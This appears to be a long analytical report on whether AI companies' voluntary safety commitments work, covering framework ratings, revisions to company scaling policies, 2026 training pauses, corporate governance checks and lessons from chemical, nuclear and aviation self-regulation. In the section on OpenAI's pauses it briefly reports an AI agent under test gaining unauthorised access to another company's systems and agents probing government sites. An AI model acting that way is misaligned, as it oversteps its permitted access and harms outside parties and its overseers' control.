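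Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent and Cohere lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company matching the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. So most companies could improve a lot by copying what their peers already do.

Companies had the most room to improve in governance, where a company that copied its peers' best practices would score 75 percent, compared with a median of 20 percent. In risk analysis it would score only 39 percent, compared with a median of 17 percent, perhaps because nobody has yet worked out how to analyze the risks of frontier models well.

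All 12 companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept. They tended to use words such as "severe" without measurable conditions. Most used phrases like "may consider" for big steps such as pausing development. Several measured risk relative to what competitors were doing, which could let standards fall across the industry. Seven scored zero on involving internal auditors.

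These grades measure what companies promise. A company could write an excellent framework and ignore it, or run a careful safety programme and describe it badly. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that they scored whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was. Their criteria, which come from an earlier proposal by Siméon Campos (also an author of this study) and others, are demanding for a young industry, and they accept that low scores may be natural in a comparison with industries that have had decades of practice.

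If a company promises to pause when a risk becomes "unacceptable", and it alone decides what is acceptable, nobody can catch it breaking the promise. A company that commits to a specific number is more exposed to embarrassment. A simple count of broken promises would therefore make the companies with the vaguest promises look best. The wording matters more now that the EU's code of practice and a California law both refer to companies' frameworks.

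### The 2026 ratings

The newest company ratings are in the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the July edition, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. They relied mostly on public material, plus a survey that five of the companies completed, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

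No company scored above a C+ in the 2026 AI Safety Index. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* reports that Anthropic came first with 2.66 on a scale where 4 is an A, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral got an F. The best grade for existential safety, which concerns catastrophic loss of control over very capable AI, was a D+.

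The index combines promises, conduct and openness, so a bad grade can have several causes. The three companies that got an F were among the four that had not answered the survey, so they may have weak safety practices or may just tell outsiders less. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that Mistral, asked about its last place, said the index does not suit its approach of releasing models for others to download and modify. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answered that the institute had contacted Mistral "many, many times".

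The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta were "moving the goalposts" by weakening earlier safety commitments, according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). A record of kept promises can mislead in another way, then, because a company can avoid breaking a promise by rewriting it before it falls due.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google take the first three places in both this index and Wang and colleagues' scores, and Anthropic leads the SaferAI ranking. This agreement offers limited reassurance because all three assessments depend heavily on what companies publish. A company that documents its work thoroughly will do well in all of them, whatever it does internally.

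Someone with direct access to a company's models could learn more. Of the 16 companies that made the White House commitments, Wang and colleagues found evidence of such access for only two, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agreements with the federal AI Safety Institute let the institute assess their models for risks. The accord provides for an outside auditor but doesn't specify what the auditor may see, so a company could hire one and show it little more than it shows everyone else.

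### Did the promises change anything?

A company can keep a promise that had no effect on its behaviour, either because it was already doing what it promised or because it started afterwards for some other reason. An assessment therefore has to establish whether the company did what it said, whether its behaviour changed after the promise, and whether it would have acted the same way without it.

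All 16 companies in Wang and colleagues' study kept the promise to report their models' capabilities. The White House need not have caused this, because companies advertise what their products can do anyway. Similarly, the Seoul commitments drew on safety frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), so promising to have one required no change from those three companies.

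If 12 companies had published frameworks by late 2025 and three had them before the Seoul summit, up to nine wrote their first one after it. The summit may have been the reason, but these companies also had competitors with frameworks, customers asking questions and European legislation on the way.

AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a post on a blog hostile to the leading companies, makes the same point about the accord, arguing that every signatory already ran all four layers of controls. That claim is probably too strong. The post gives no company-by-company evidence, and seven of the 12 frameworks in the SaferAI study scored zero on internal audit, though a company may have auditors and not mention them.

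None of the studies can show what effect a promise had, and some were not designed to. Wang and colleagues partly answer whether companies kept their promises, but they have no scores from before July 2023, so they can't show change. They recommend that companies report what they did about a promise six months after making it, partly to reveal whether it changed anything. Stelling and colleagues describe what companies have promised. The Future of Life Institute repeats its index about twice a year, which could reveal trends, but the number of indicators has changed from 33 to 37 between editions, making them harder to compare.

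To isolate the effect of signing, a study would need to include companies that did not sign and measure practices before the signing. Suppose signatories went from following 30 percent of a list of practices to 60 percent, while similar companies that had not signed went from 20 to 40. The best estimate of the effect would be 10 points, the difference between the signatories' 30-point gain and the others' 20-point gain. This works only if the two groups would otherwise have improved at the same pace, and companies that volunteer to sign may be the ones already planning to improve. A similar difference between companies may explain why the July 2023 signatories averaged 69 percent and the September group 45 percent, although both had more than 15 months to publish evidence. Wang and colleagues guess that the July group's business practices fitted the commitments better.

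This method is hard to apply to the 2023 promises. Most of the leading American developers signed at the same time, and in the same month Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. Any improvement after July 2023 could be due to the promises or to the Forum. Researchers could still compare, within each company, something it promised with something similar that it did not. For example, the White House commitment covers marking AI-generated audio and images, but not text. If companies began to mark images soon after signing but not text, the promise might have mattered, though text is also harder to mark.

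The accord offers a better chance to test whether commitments change what companies do, if an outside group acts before 31 December. The group could record which of the four layers each signatory already has, do the same for Microsoft and Amazon as a comparison, and repeat the exercise in a year. With six signatories and two comparison companies, the result would be suggestive at best. Dated internal documents would add more. For example, board minutes showing that directors first discussed an external auditor in October 2026, and cited the accord, would be stronger evidence than any difference in averages.

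### The case for promises

Defenders of voluntary commitments can accept most of this and still think the promises were worthwhile. Companies can try different methods before a government settles on one, and can follow a single approach across many countries. Good practice may also spread. The six companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum at the end of 2024 took the top six places in Wang and colleagues' ranking, averaging 74 percent against 41 percent for the others. The forum has published technical reports meant partly to help companies meet their commitments. But its members are also among the richest companies on the list, so they could probably have done well without it.

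Anthropic has a web page that lists all its voluntary commitments and what it has done about each. Wang and colleagues single out the page as something every company could copy, but note that it does not prove Anthropic has met anyone else's standard.

The promises may also have made it easier to write laws. Legislators in California and officials in Brussels could refer to safety frameworks because some companies had already written them. The accord similarly states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The National Law Review article offers some support for that approach. A legal duty to have working controls and independent tests could outlast detailed rules on how to build a model, which new technology would soon make obsolete.

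AI Central reads the same sentence as a warning. If Congress turns the accord into law, six large companies will have written rules that fit the staff and systems they already have, while smaller developers will have to start from nothing. That would be the entry-barrier form of capture. The worry would be weaker if the law exempted small developers, and the accord itself places no burden on developers that did not sign.

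Voluntary commitments can also take the place of law. The companies made their 2023 commitments to cover the time until regulation arrived. Three years later, with public alarm about AI rising, the administration responded with another voluntary accord, which Trump described as corporate "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The federal task force that agreed the accord's dates with the companies has 120 days from early October, or until about the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. The accord's last deadline falls just before then. Officials should know by that point whether six companies hired auditors, but they may not know what the auditors found unless the companies share the results.

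## Can an AI company bind itself?

A company can sincerely want a safety rule and still drop it, because how much the rule disadvantages the company depends on what competitors do. Weakening a safety promise therefore doesn't prove that the company never meant it, though people often conclude this and are sometimes right.

### Why a sincere company might drop its rule

Two hypothetical companies, A and B, must each choose whether to develop their next model carefully or fast. The invented scores below show how much each company likes each outcome, counting both its profits and its wish to avoid a disaster. A's score comes first.

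| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 10, 10 | 2, 9 |
| **A is fast** | 9, 2 | 5, 5 |

Both companies prefer that both be careful. Cheating on a careful rival would lower a company's payoff from 10 to 9. The worst result for either is to be careful alone, because it loses customers and researchers and still faces the risk from its rival.

A cannot see what B is doing, though, so it has to guess. If A thinks there is a 60 percent chance that B is careful, then being careful is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8 to A on average, and being fast is worth 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 5 = 7.4. A therefore goes fast, although it would rather both were careful. It would need to be more than 75 percent confident that B is careful to choose otherwise. If each company can verify what the other is doing, for example through inspectors with access to both, A's confidence can rise to nearly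 100 percent. Being careful is then worth about 10 to A and being fast about 9, so A chooses to be careful even without a penalty for going fast.

Verification does less for companies that care less about safety. Suppose going fast while the rival was careful scored 12 instead of 9. Going fast would then be the better choice whatever the rival did, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. Learning that the rival was careful would only make cheating more attractive. Verification can still help if the companies face the same choice repeatedly. Over four quarters, undetected cheating would score 48, compared with 40 for staying careful. If the rival spotted the cheating after one quarter and went fast too, the cheater would score only 12 + 5 + 5 + 5 = 27. But the threat of retaliation can't deter cheating in the last quarter, so it also does little to restrain a company that expects the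 next model to decide the race.

Real developers face more than one rival, and some rivals may refuse inspection. A company that wants to move fast can also exaggerate its doubts about its rivals. Companies have used this kind of reasoning to explain most of the changes to their safety frameworks.

### Anthropic's scaling policy

Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recounts that Anthropic later described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risks acceptable.

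From the start, in 2023, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor being close to causing a global catastrophe. In October 2024 it widened this exception to cover cases where another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. It said that if it used the exception, it would press the US government to regulate.

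Smaller revisions followed. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that in March 2025 the company dropped a promise to define the tests for each new level of danger before building models at the level below. On 14 May 2025 it stopped requiring its third-level security to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected at that level. Anthropic reasoned that the danger at this level comes mostly from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which a few dishonest employees would hardly affect. That is plausible, but a company that weakens a standard just before it has to meet it will appear to be doing so for its own convenience.

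The largest change came on 24 February 2026. Anthropic stopped promising to pause whenever its own safeguards fell short. It now commits to delaying in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning roughly one that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers or that comes with a doubling in the pace of AI progress:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
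- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a convincing safety argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Anthropic wrote that if a careful company paused while others moved ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, which it called a collective action problem. It also told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Williams and Freund report another reason, which is that the old policy penalized Anthropic for admitting that a model had become dangerous, since doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

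Many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and some concluded that no lab's safety commitments were worth anything. Defenders could point to an exception in the old policy. But a commenter on the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that nobody would naturally read "if needed, we will delay" as "unless other groups are not also delaying". Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding promise and did not correct it.

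The other complaint, from Williams and Freund, was that a pause by a leading company would have been a credible warning and might have pushed governments to act. A report in which the company admits unacceptable risk but carries on will not have the same effect. Williams and Freund still came to view the new policy fairly favourably, because Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added regular public risk reports. They also thought the company was unlikely to have honoured the old promise when it mattered.

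The new policy also changes the default, which may matter more than the wording about pauses. Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards and allow itself to weaken them if rivals did not match them. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals do the same. Two companies that each wait for the other to be careful first will both go fast, even if both would prefer not to.

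The collective action argument explains why Anthropic gave up an open-ended pause, but not why it committed to so little else. Williams and Freund suggest a minimum level of staffing for safety goals, or a board vote before the release of any model above a certain capability. Neither would do much to reduce a company's lead over its competitors.

### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind had moved in this direction a year before Anthropic. In the May 2024 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it said it would pause development or deployment, or add other protections, if a model reached a warning threshold before its safeguards were ready. In February 2025 it recast its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted them too. It argued that such protections reduce the risk to society only if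 all relevant developers have them.

This is a good argument about safeguards against theft, because a thief who can steal a similar model elsewhere doesn't need Google's. It is weaker for the company's other safeguards. A developer that stops its model from deceiving its operators removes that danger from its own systems, whatever other developers do. Not all of Google DeepMind's revisions have loosened its framework. In September 2025 it added harmful manipulation to its list of dangers.

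Stelling and colleagues, whose scores for 12 frameworks appear in the previous section, found that some companies had weakened commitments without clear justification. They argue that outsiders can't easily tell sensible adaptation from retreat unless companies publish a log of changes and the reasons for them. Anthropic publishes such a log, which is partly why critics can describe its retreat precisely.

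OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, barred further development of any model whose risk after safeguards was rated "critical". In April 2025 the company added that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised first to confirm that the risks had changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, to check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

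These conditions are stricter than Google DeepMind's, but OpenAI judges for itself whether they are met. They could also lead to a gradual decline in safeguards. Suppose three companies have safeguards worth 8 points and a fourth has safeguards worth 4. Each of the three could drop to 5 and still be more protective than the fourth. If the fourth then fell to 2, they could drop to 3. Checking that each step adds little to the overall risk might not stop this, because each step would be small. The Rundown AI, a newsletter, cites the clause as a sign of how hard it is for competing labs to sustain restraint. OpenAI has not announced any use of the clause.

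### When companies stopped anyway

Companies have sometimes delayed work despite competition. In February 2025, Anthropic's safety staff warned its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help someone make biological weapons. He postponed the release for nearly a week of tests while closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on Bloomberg reporting. In the tests, the model was less capable than the staff had feared, and Anthropic released it.

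OpenAI's pauses lasted longer. In July 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was testing gained unauthorised access to another company's computer systems. On 18 August OpenAI said it had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on models it was preparing for release, and had put its largest planned training run on hold. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company was also moving resources to safety.

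OpenAI's second reason for the August pause was that early results suggested Astra, its next major model, could reach the "Critical" threshold for hacking in OpenAI's own framework, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*. The framework requires stronger safeguards before development of such a model can resume, and ARY News' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026) reports that much of the work on Astra was still suspended when the company made its announcement. This is the best evidence that a company's own written rule has stopped it from doing something it wanted to do. But smaller training runs continued, and OpenAI might have paused without the rule because it was under intense scrutiny after the July intrusion.

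On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that the company also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, for the second time in three months.

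On 30 November the leaders of both companies cited their own pauses while calling for tighter rules (Grande, 2026). OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost" and that it was making such decisions without knowing whether other labs had comparable standards.

Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the company had raised the safety standard it required before training. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that it also introduced a 14-day wait before it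 uses a newly trained model for research on future models.

It is hard to judge from outside how much these pauses set a company back. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would use up about half of a three-month lead. But Amodei acknowledged in a note to his essay that smaller-scale research continues and will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

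A slowdown can also suit a company's finances. A longer Chinese version of that article, UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, cites the Semafor editor Reed Albergotti, who argues that each new model costs far more than the last, so investors can see a clearer path to profit if the companies stop spending billions on an endless race. If he is right, a pause is weaker evidence of sacrifice than it seems, especially if every leading company joins, because a company that slowed down alone would save money but might lose customers.

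Anthropic's November delay is in one respect better evidence of self-restraint than OpenAI's pauses, because it did not follow an embarrassing incident at the time. But Anthropic's promises probably did not require it, since Amodei's remark about how close the companies are makes it hard to believe that Anthropic has clear evidence of a lasting lead. The policy allows the company to delay in other circumstances, and says it would "strongly consider" doing so. In February Anthropic dropped a promise to pause, and in November it chose to delay. The delay is some evidence of its managers' current intentions, but little evidence of what they would do if a pause threatened the company.

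In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes a "race to the top", in which responsible practices attract recruits and rivals copy them. He rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He also wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", a line quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

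Thezvi replies that Amodei never explains why he would notice that safety had become impossible, or why he would then stop. He also argues that a race to the top still speeds up the race to build more powerful AI. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Such verification would help two sincere companies trust each other, but Thezvi reports that evaluators have so far received less access than promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

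Fudan University's summary of a report on pause mechanisms reaches the same conclusion as the payoff table. A lab that stops alone would fall behind without making the world much safer, so a pause should be conditional on verified pauses by others. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is more hopeful about voluntary action. In September he said he expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common "until shared safety bars are established", according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026). Antitrust law determines whether companies may agree on a joint slowdown.

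### Public benefit corporations

A company's promise is more dependable if someone other than its managers can enforce it. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of the people their conduct affects. This duty protects directors who sacrifice profit for safety but does little to make them do so. Only shareholders can sue over how directors balance these interests, so a member of the public who thinks a model is dangerous cannot. Such suits are rare, and directors have wide discretion.

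A stock market listing makes these suits easier to bring. Shareholders in an unlisted company need at least 2 percent of its shares to sue. In a listed company, they need 2 percent or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026, and its value later settled at around $1.3 trillion, so 2 percent would be $26 billion. Thousands of investors could meet the $2 million threshold, including some who think the company is too cautious.

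Shareholders can also vote to give up a company's public benefit status, as Elon Musk's xAI did in 2024. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes, so no other shareholder can overrule him. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a similar majority at Alphabet, which owns Google. DeepMind spent years asking Google for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021.

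### OpenAI's nonprofit

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, and the nonprofit's board kept control when it set up a for-profit arm in 2019. In November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman returned as chief executive five days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

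Formally, the directors could overrule anyone at the company. In practice, their power was limited because the staff and computing power that made up most of the company's value could go elsewhere. It is hard to say whether this was a failure of safety governance, since the board did not clearly explain its decision and the dispute may not have been mainly about safety.

In late 2024 OpenAI proposed ending its nonprofit's control of the company. It abandoned that plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities. That October the company completed its conversion to a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, then held about 26 percent of the shares, Microsoft held about 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the rest.

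Under the conditions the attorneys general attached, the foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. The foundation's safety committee can require extra precautions, including stopping the release of a model that the company's own thresholds would allow. OpenAI must also give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

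On paper, these powers are stronger than Anthropic's. The foundation can overrule the company's directors, its safety committee can overrule managers on a release, and the attorneys general can go to court if OpenAI breaks its undertakings. But nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they would largely have been overruling their own decisions. The conditions gave OpenAI a year to have at least two foundation directors who did not sit on the company's board.

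OpenAI has not announced any case in which the committee blocked a model. Accounts of OpenAI's 2026 pauses credit management and researchers. The committee may have had a role in private, or may not have needed to use its power because managers stopped first.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's check is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust can elect a growing number of directors, eventually a majority, and has used this power, for example to choose Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings in 2025. Trustees can influence the company through these choices, but they do not run it.

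The trustees have less say over models. Under Anthropic's July 2026 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is the executive in charge of the policy, decide whether the company's risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. The board and the trust must both approve only when the company relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk that rivals already create. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to demand an outside review of a risk report, and it must approve the choice of reviewers.

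The board approves changes to the policy after consulting the trust, so the trustees could not veto the February decision to drop the promise to pause. They could eventually have replaced the directors who approved it. Under the design Anthropic published in 2023, a large enough supermajority of shareholders can amend the trust's powers without its consent. Nobody has publicly tested either power in a dispute over safety.

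### What a listing changes

Investors who bought Anthropic shares in November expect the company to grow. According to a CNN report carried by Scripps News, the company faces pressure to maintain its safety values while managing Wall Street's expectations. The more employees' wealth depends on the share price, the more money a pause would cost the people who would have to propose it.

The first evidence doesn't show investors punishing restraint. On 30 November, the day Amodei announced the delay, Anthropic's shares rose 16 percent, according to the longer UA.News article. But a broker began recommending the stock that day and the company also joined a major share index, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. Investors may also have expected a short delay. UA.News cites Yahoo Finance's view that a delay lasting beyond January could affect results in the second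 half of 2027.

A stock market listing can also make some promises harder to break quietly, because a public company that misleads investors about its safety practices risks a securities lawsuit. But vague aims seldom lead to liability, so the company's lawyers have a reason to replace precise commitments with vague ones.

### Staff as a check

Employees can influence AI companies because they know things outsiders cannot see and because companies compete to hire them. In September, OpenAI stopped a rollout because of its researchers' concerns. After the July intrusion, more than 1,000 technology employees petitioned the US government to support a coordinated slowdown, according to ARY News. They turned to the government because they could not slow the whole industry by persuading their own employers.

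Anthropic's policy gives staff some formal ways to object. At least 200 employees receive the complete risk reports, and staff can report breaches anonymously. The company also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid former staff from criticising it, in ways that discourage people from raising safety concerns. OpenAI and Anthropic both included such clauses in some departure agreements until critics objected in 2024. These company rules are separate from legal protection for whistleblowers.

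Others have objected by leaving. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026, accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives by rushing towards AI that improves itself. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left by early October and called the company's culture "broken" (Digital Market Reports, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary.

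Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that safety worries went mainstream after Coxon's resignation. On 12 September, Amodei published his first call for a slowdown, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), and committed Anthropic to admitting independent evaluators. Altman soon said OpenAI would do the same. But Amodei attributed his change of mind partly to how fast AI had advanced since the summer, and the July intrusion had already alarmed the industry, so it is unclear how much the resignation contributed.

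Resigning also has a drawback for safety, because the people most worried about the risks are no longer there to object. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, argued in October 2026 that safety-minded staff should leave the frontier labs anyway. Amodei's "race to the top" conflicts with that advice because it relies on such people choosing the more careful company and telling its rivals why.

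Staff don't always push for caution. In 2023 OpenAI's employees used their leverage to restore a chief executive the board had removed. That leverage may also shrink as AI does more of the research. Anthropic's policy defines its most serious threshold partly as the point at which models could replace all its research scientists and engineers. A company with such models could ignore those employees' threats to resign.

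## When has self-regulation worked in other industries?

Competitors may be able to bind a company that cannot bind itself, if the industry writes common rules and enforces them. In September 2026 OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulatory body, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. Other dangerous industries have tried something similar, and their results have varied widely.

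### Chemical manufacturers

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Polls found that most Americans did not distinguish between individual chemical companies, and favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. The industry's trade association responded in the late 1980s with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt.

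Responsible Care listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Members had to keep reducing their waste, for example, but chose their own targets. Each company graded its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members called its approach to enforcement a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members that fell short but had never done so.

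King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the chemical industry's self-regulation program, Responsible Care, worked. They used federal records of toxic releases from 3,606 facilities, owned by about 1,500 firms, between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with what they would expect for its size and line of business. Dirtier firms were more likely to join. Members then improved more slowly than non-members, although this gap was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. That test relies only on the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it could easily miss an effect.

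The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly 50 percent over the same years. If there had been no non-members to compare with, the association could have cited this fall as proof that its programme worked.

King and Lenox's comparison is weakened by the fact that firms chose whether to join. If firms that struggled to cut pollution joined to get help, the programme would look worse than it was. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) looked for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were studying. For example, if regulators in New Jersey press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there, joining costs Dow less. If Dow then joins, its plant in Louisiana also becomes a member's plant, for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. Across 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, they found that members' plants emitted 15.9 percent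 more toxicity-weighted pollution than equivalent plants of non-members, a gap equal to about four years of the average decline in the sample.

The size of the harm is uncertain. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, a working paper with a smaller sample, the same economists found no average effect on pollution per employee in most versions of the test and an increase of 7 to 9 percent in a few. But neither they nor King and Lenox found that membership reduced pollution on average.

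Membership did appear to reduce accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that it prevented about three per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69 percent. When they instead matched members' plants with similar ones, the estimate was 0.66 per 100. One possible explanation for the contrast with emissions is that self-regulation works better when the company bears the damage itself. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while its emissions mostly harm other people.

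From 2005 the association required independent auditors to certify its members. In *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) compared members' emissions before and after the change with those of other chemical plants. In the published version, which covers 821 plants, they found no discernible average effect. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic found none on accidents either. The auditors checked that a company had a system for managing its environmental goals, but they did not set emissions limits. The programme also had less to add, because by 2002 government rules covered 75 percent of its original activities, up from 13 percent in 1988.

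### Nuclear operators

The best-known success is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American nuclear utilities founded in December 1979 after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania that March. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, tells INPO's history based on well over 100 interviews. The title refers to the utilities' discovery that an accident at one operator could ruin them all.

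According to *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the US government commission's 2011 report on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, INPO then sent about 20 people to inspect each site every two years. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that inspection only. They spent two weeks at the plant and several more preparing and writing up their findings. INPO had a budget of $99 million a year and matched the industry's salaries, so it could hire people who knew as much as those they inspected.

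INPO graded each site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, its president gathered the chief executives of the 26 utilities in a private room and read out every grade. The chief executive of a site graded 4 had to explain it on the spot, and a site graded 5 had to shut down. The utilities' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, charged lower premiums for sites with good grades. It would probably have stopped covering a utility that left INPO.

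The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) backed INPO's oversight with its power to shut plants down. In the mid-1980s, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including workers asleep on the job. INPO found the company's response inadequate, and the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. An industry panel convened by INPO then condemned the company's recovery plan, and several of the company's top executives lost their jobs.

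Some in the industry give the regulator less credit. Michael Morris, who ran a utility with a nuclear plant, called chief executives' involvement "the key to the success of INPO" in Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). The Peach Bottom case suggests that peer pressure could fail until the regulator acted, though the industry's own panel also mattered.

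American plants now have far fewer emergency shutdowns than in the 1980s, and the country has not had another accident like Three Mile Island. It is hard to know how much of this INPO caused, because every operator joined, leaving no non-members for comparison, and the accident also brought a backlash from regulators. The evidence that INPO succeeded is therefore weaker in design than the evidence that Responsible Care failed. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has also criticised some of INPO's inspections as too lenient and questioned whether an industry-funded institute can be impartial.

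The arrangement is now under strain. Camacho (2026) reported in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. The NRC also plans to inspect plants less often, which its chair justifies partly by citing the industry's strong safety culture. If Rees is right about how the regulator and INPO depend on each other, this could weaken both.

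### Boeing and the 737 MAX

In aircraft certification, the government keeps formal responsibility but delegates much of the checking to the manufacturer's employees. Since 2009 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has let Boeing manage a unit of its own engineers who decide, on the FAA's behalf, whether many parts of a design meet safety rules. In 2011 the oil spill commission praised the FAA's use of company engineers as a good example of government and industry sharing experts.

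The 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with new software, MCAS, that relied on a single sensor and could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. Crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019 killed 346 people.

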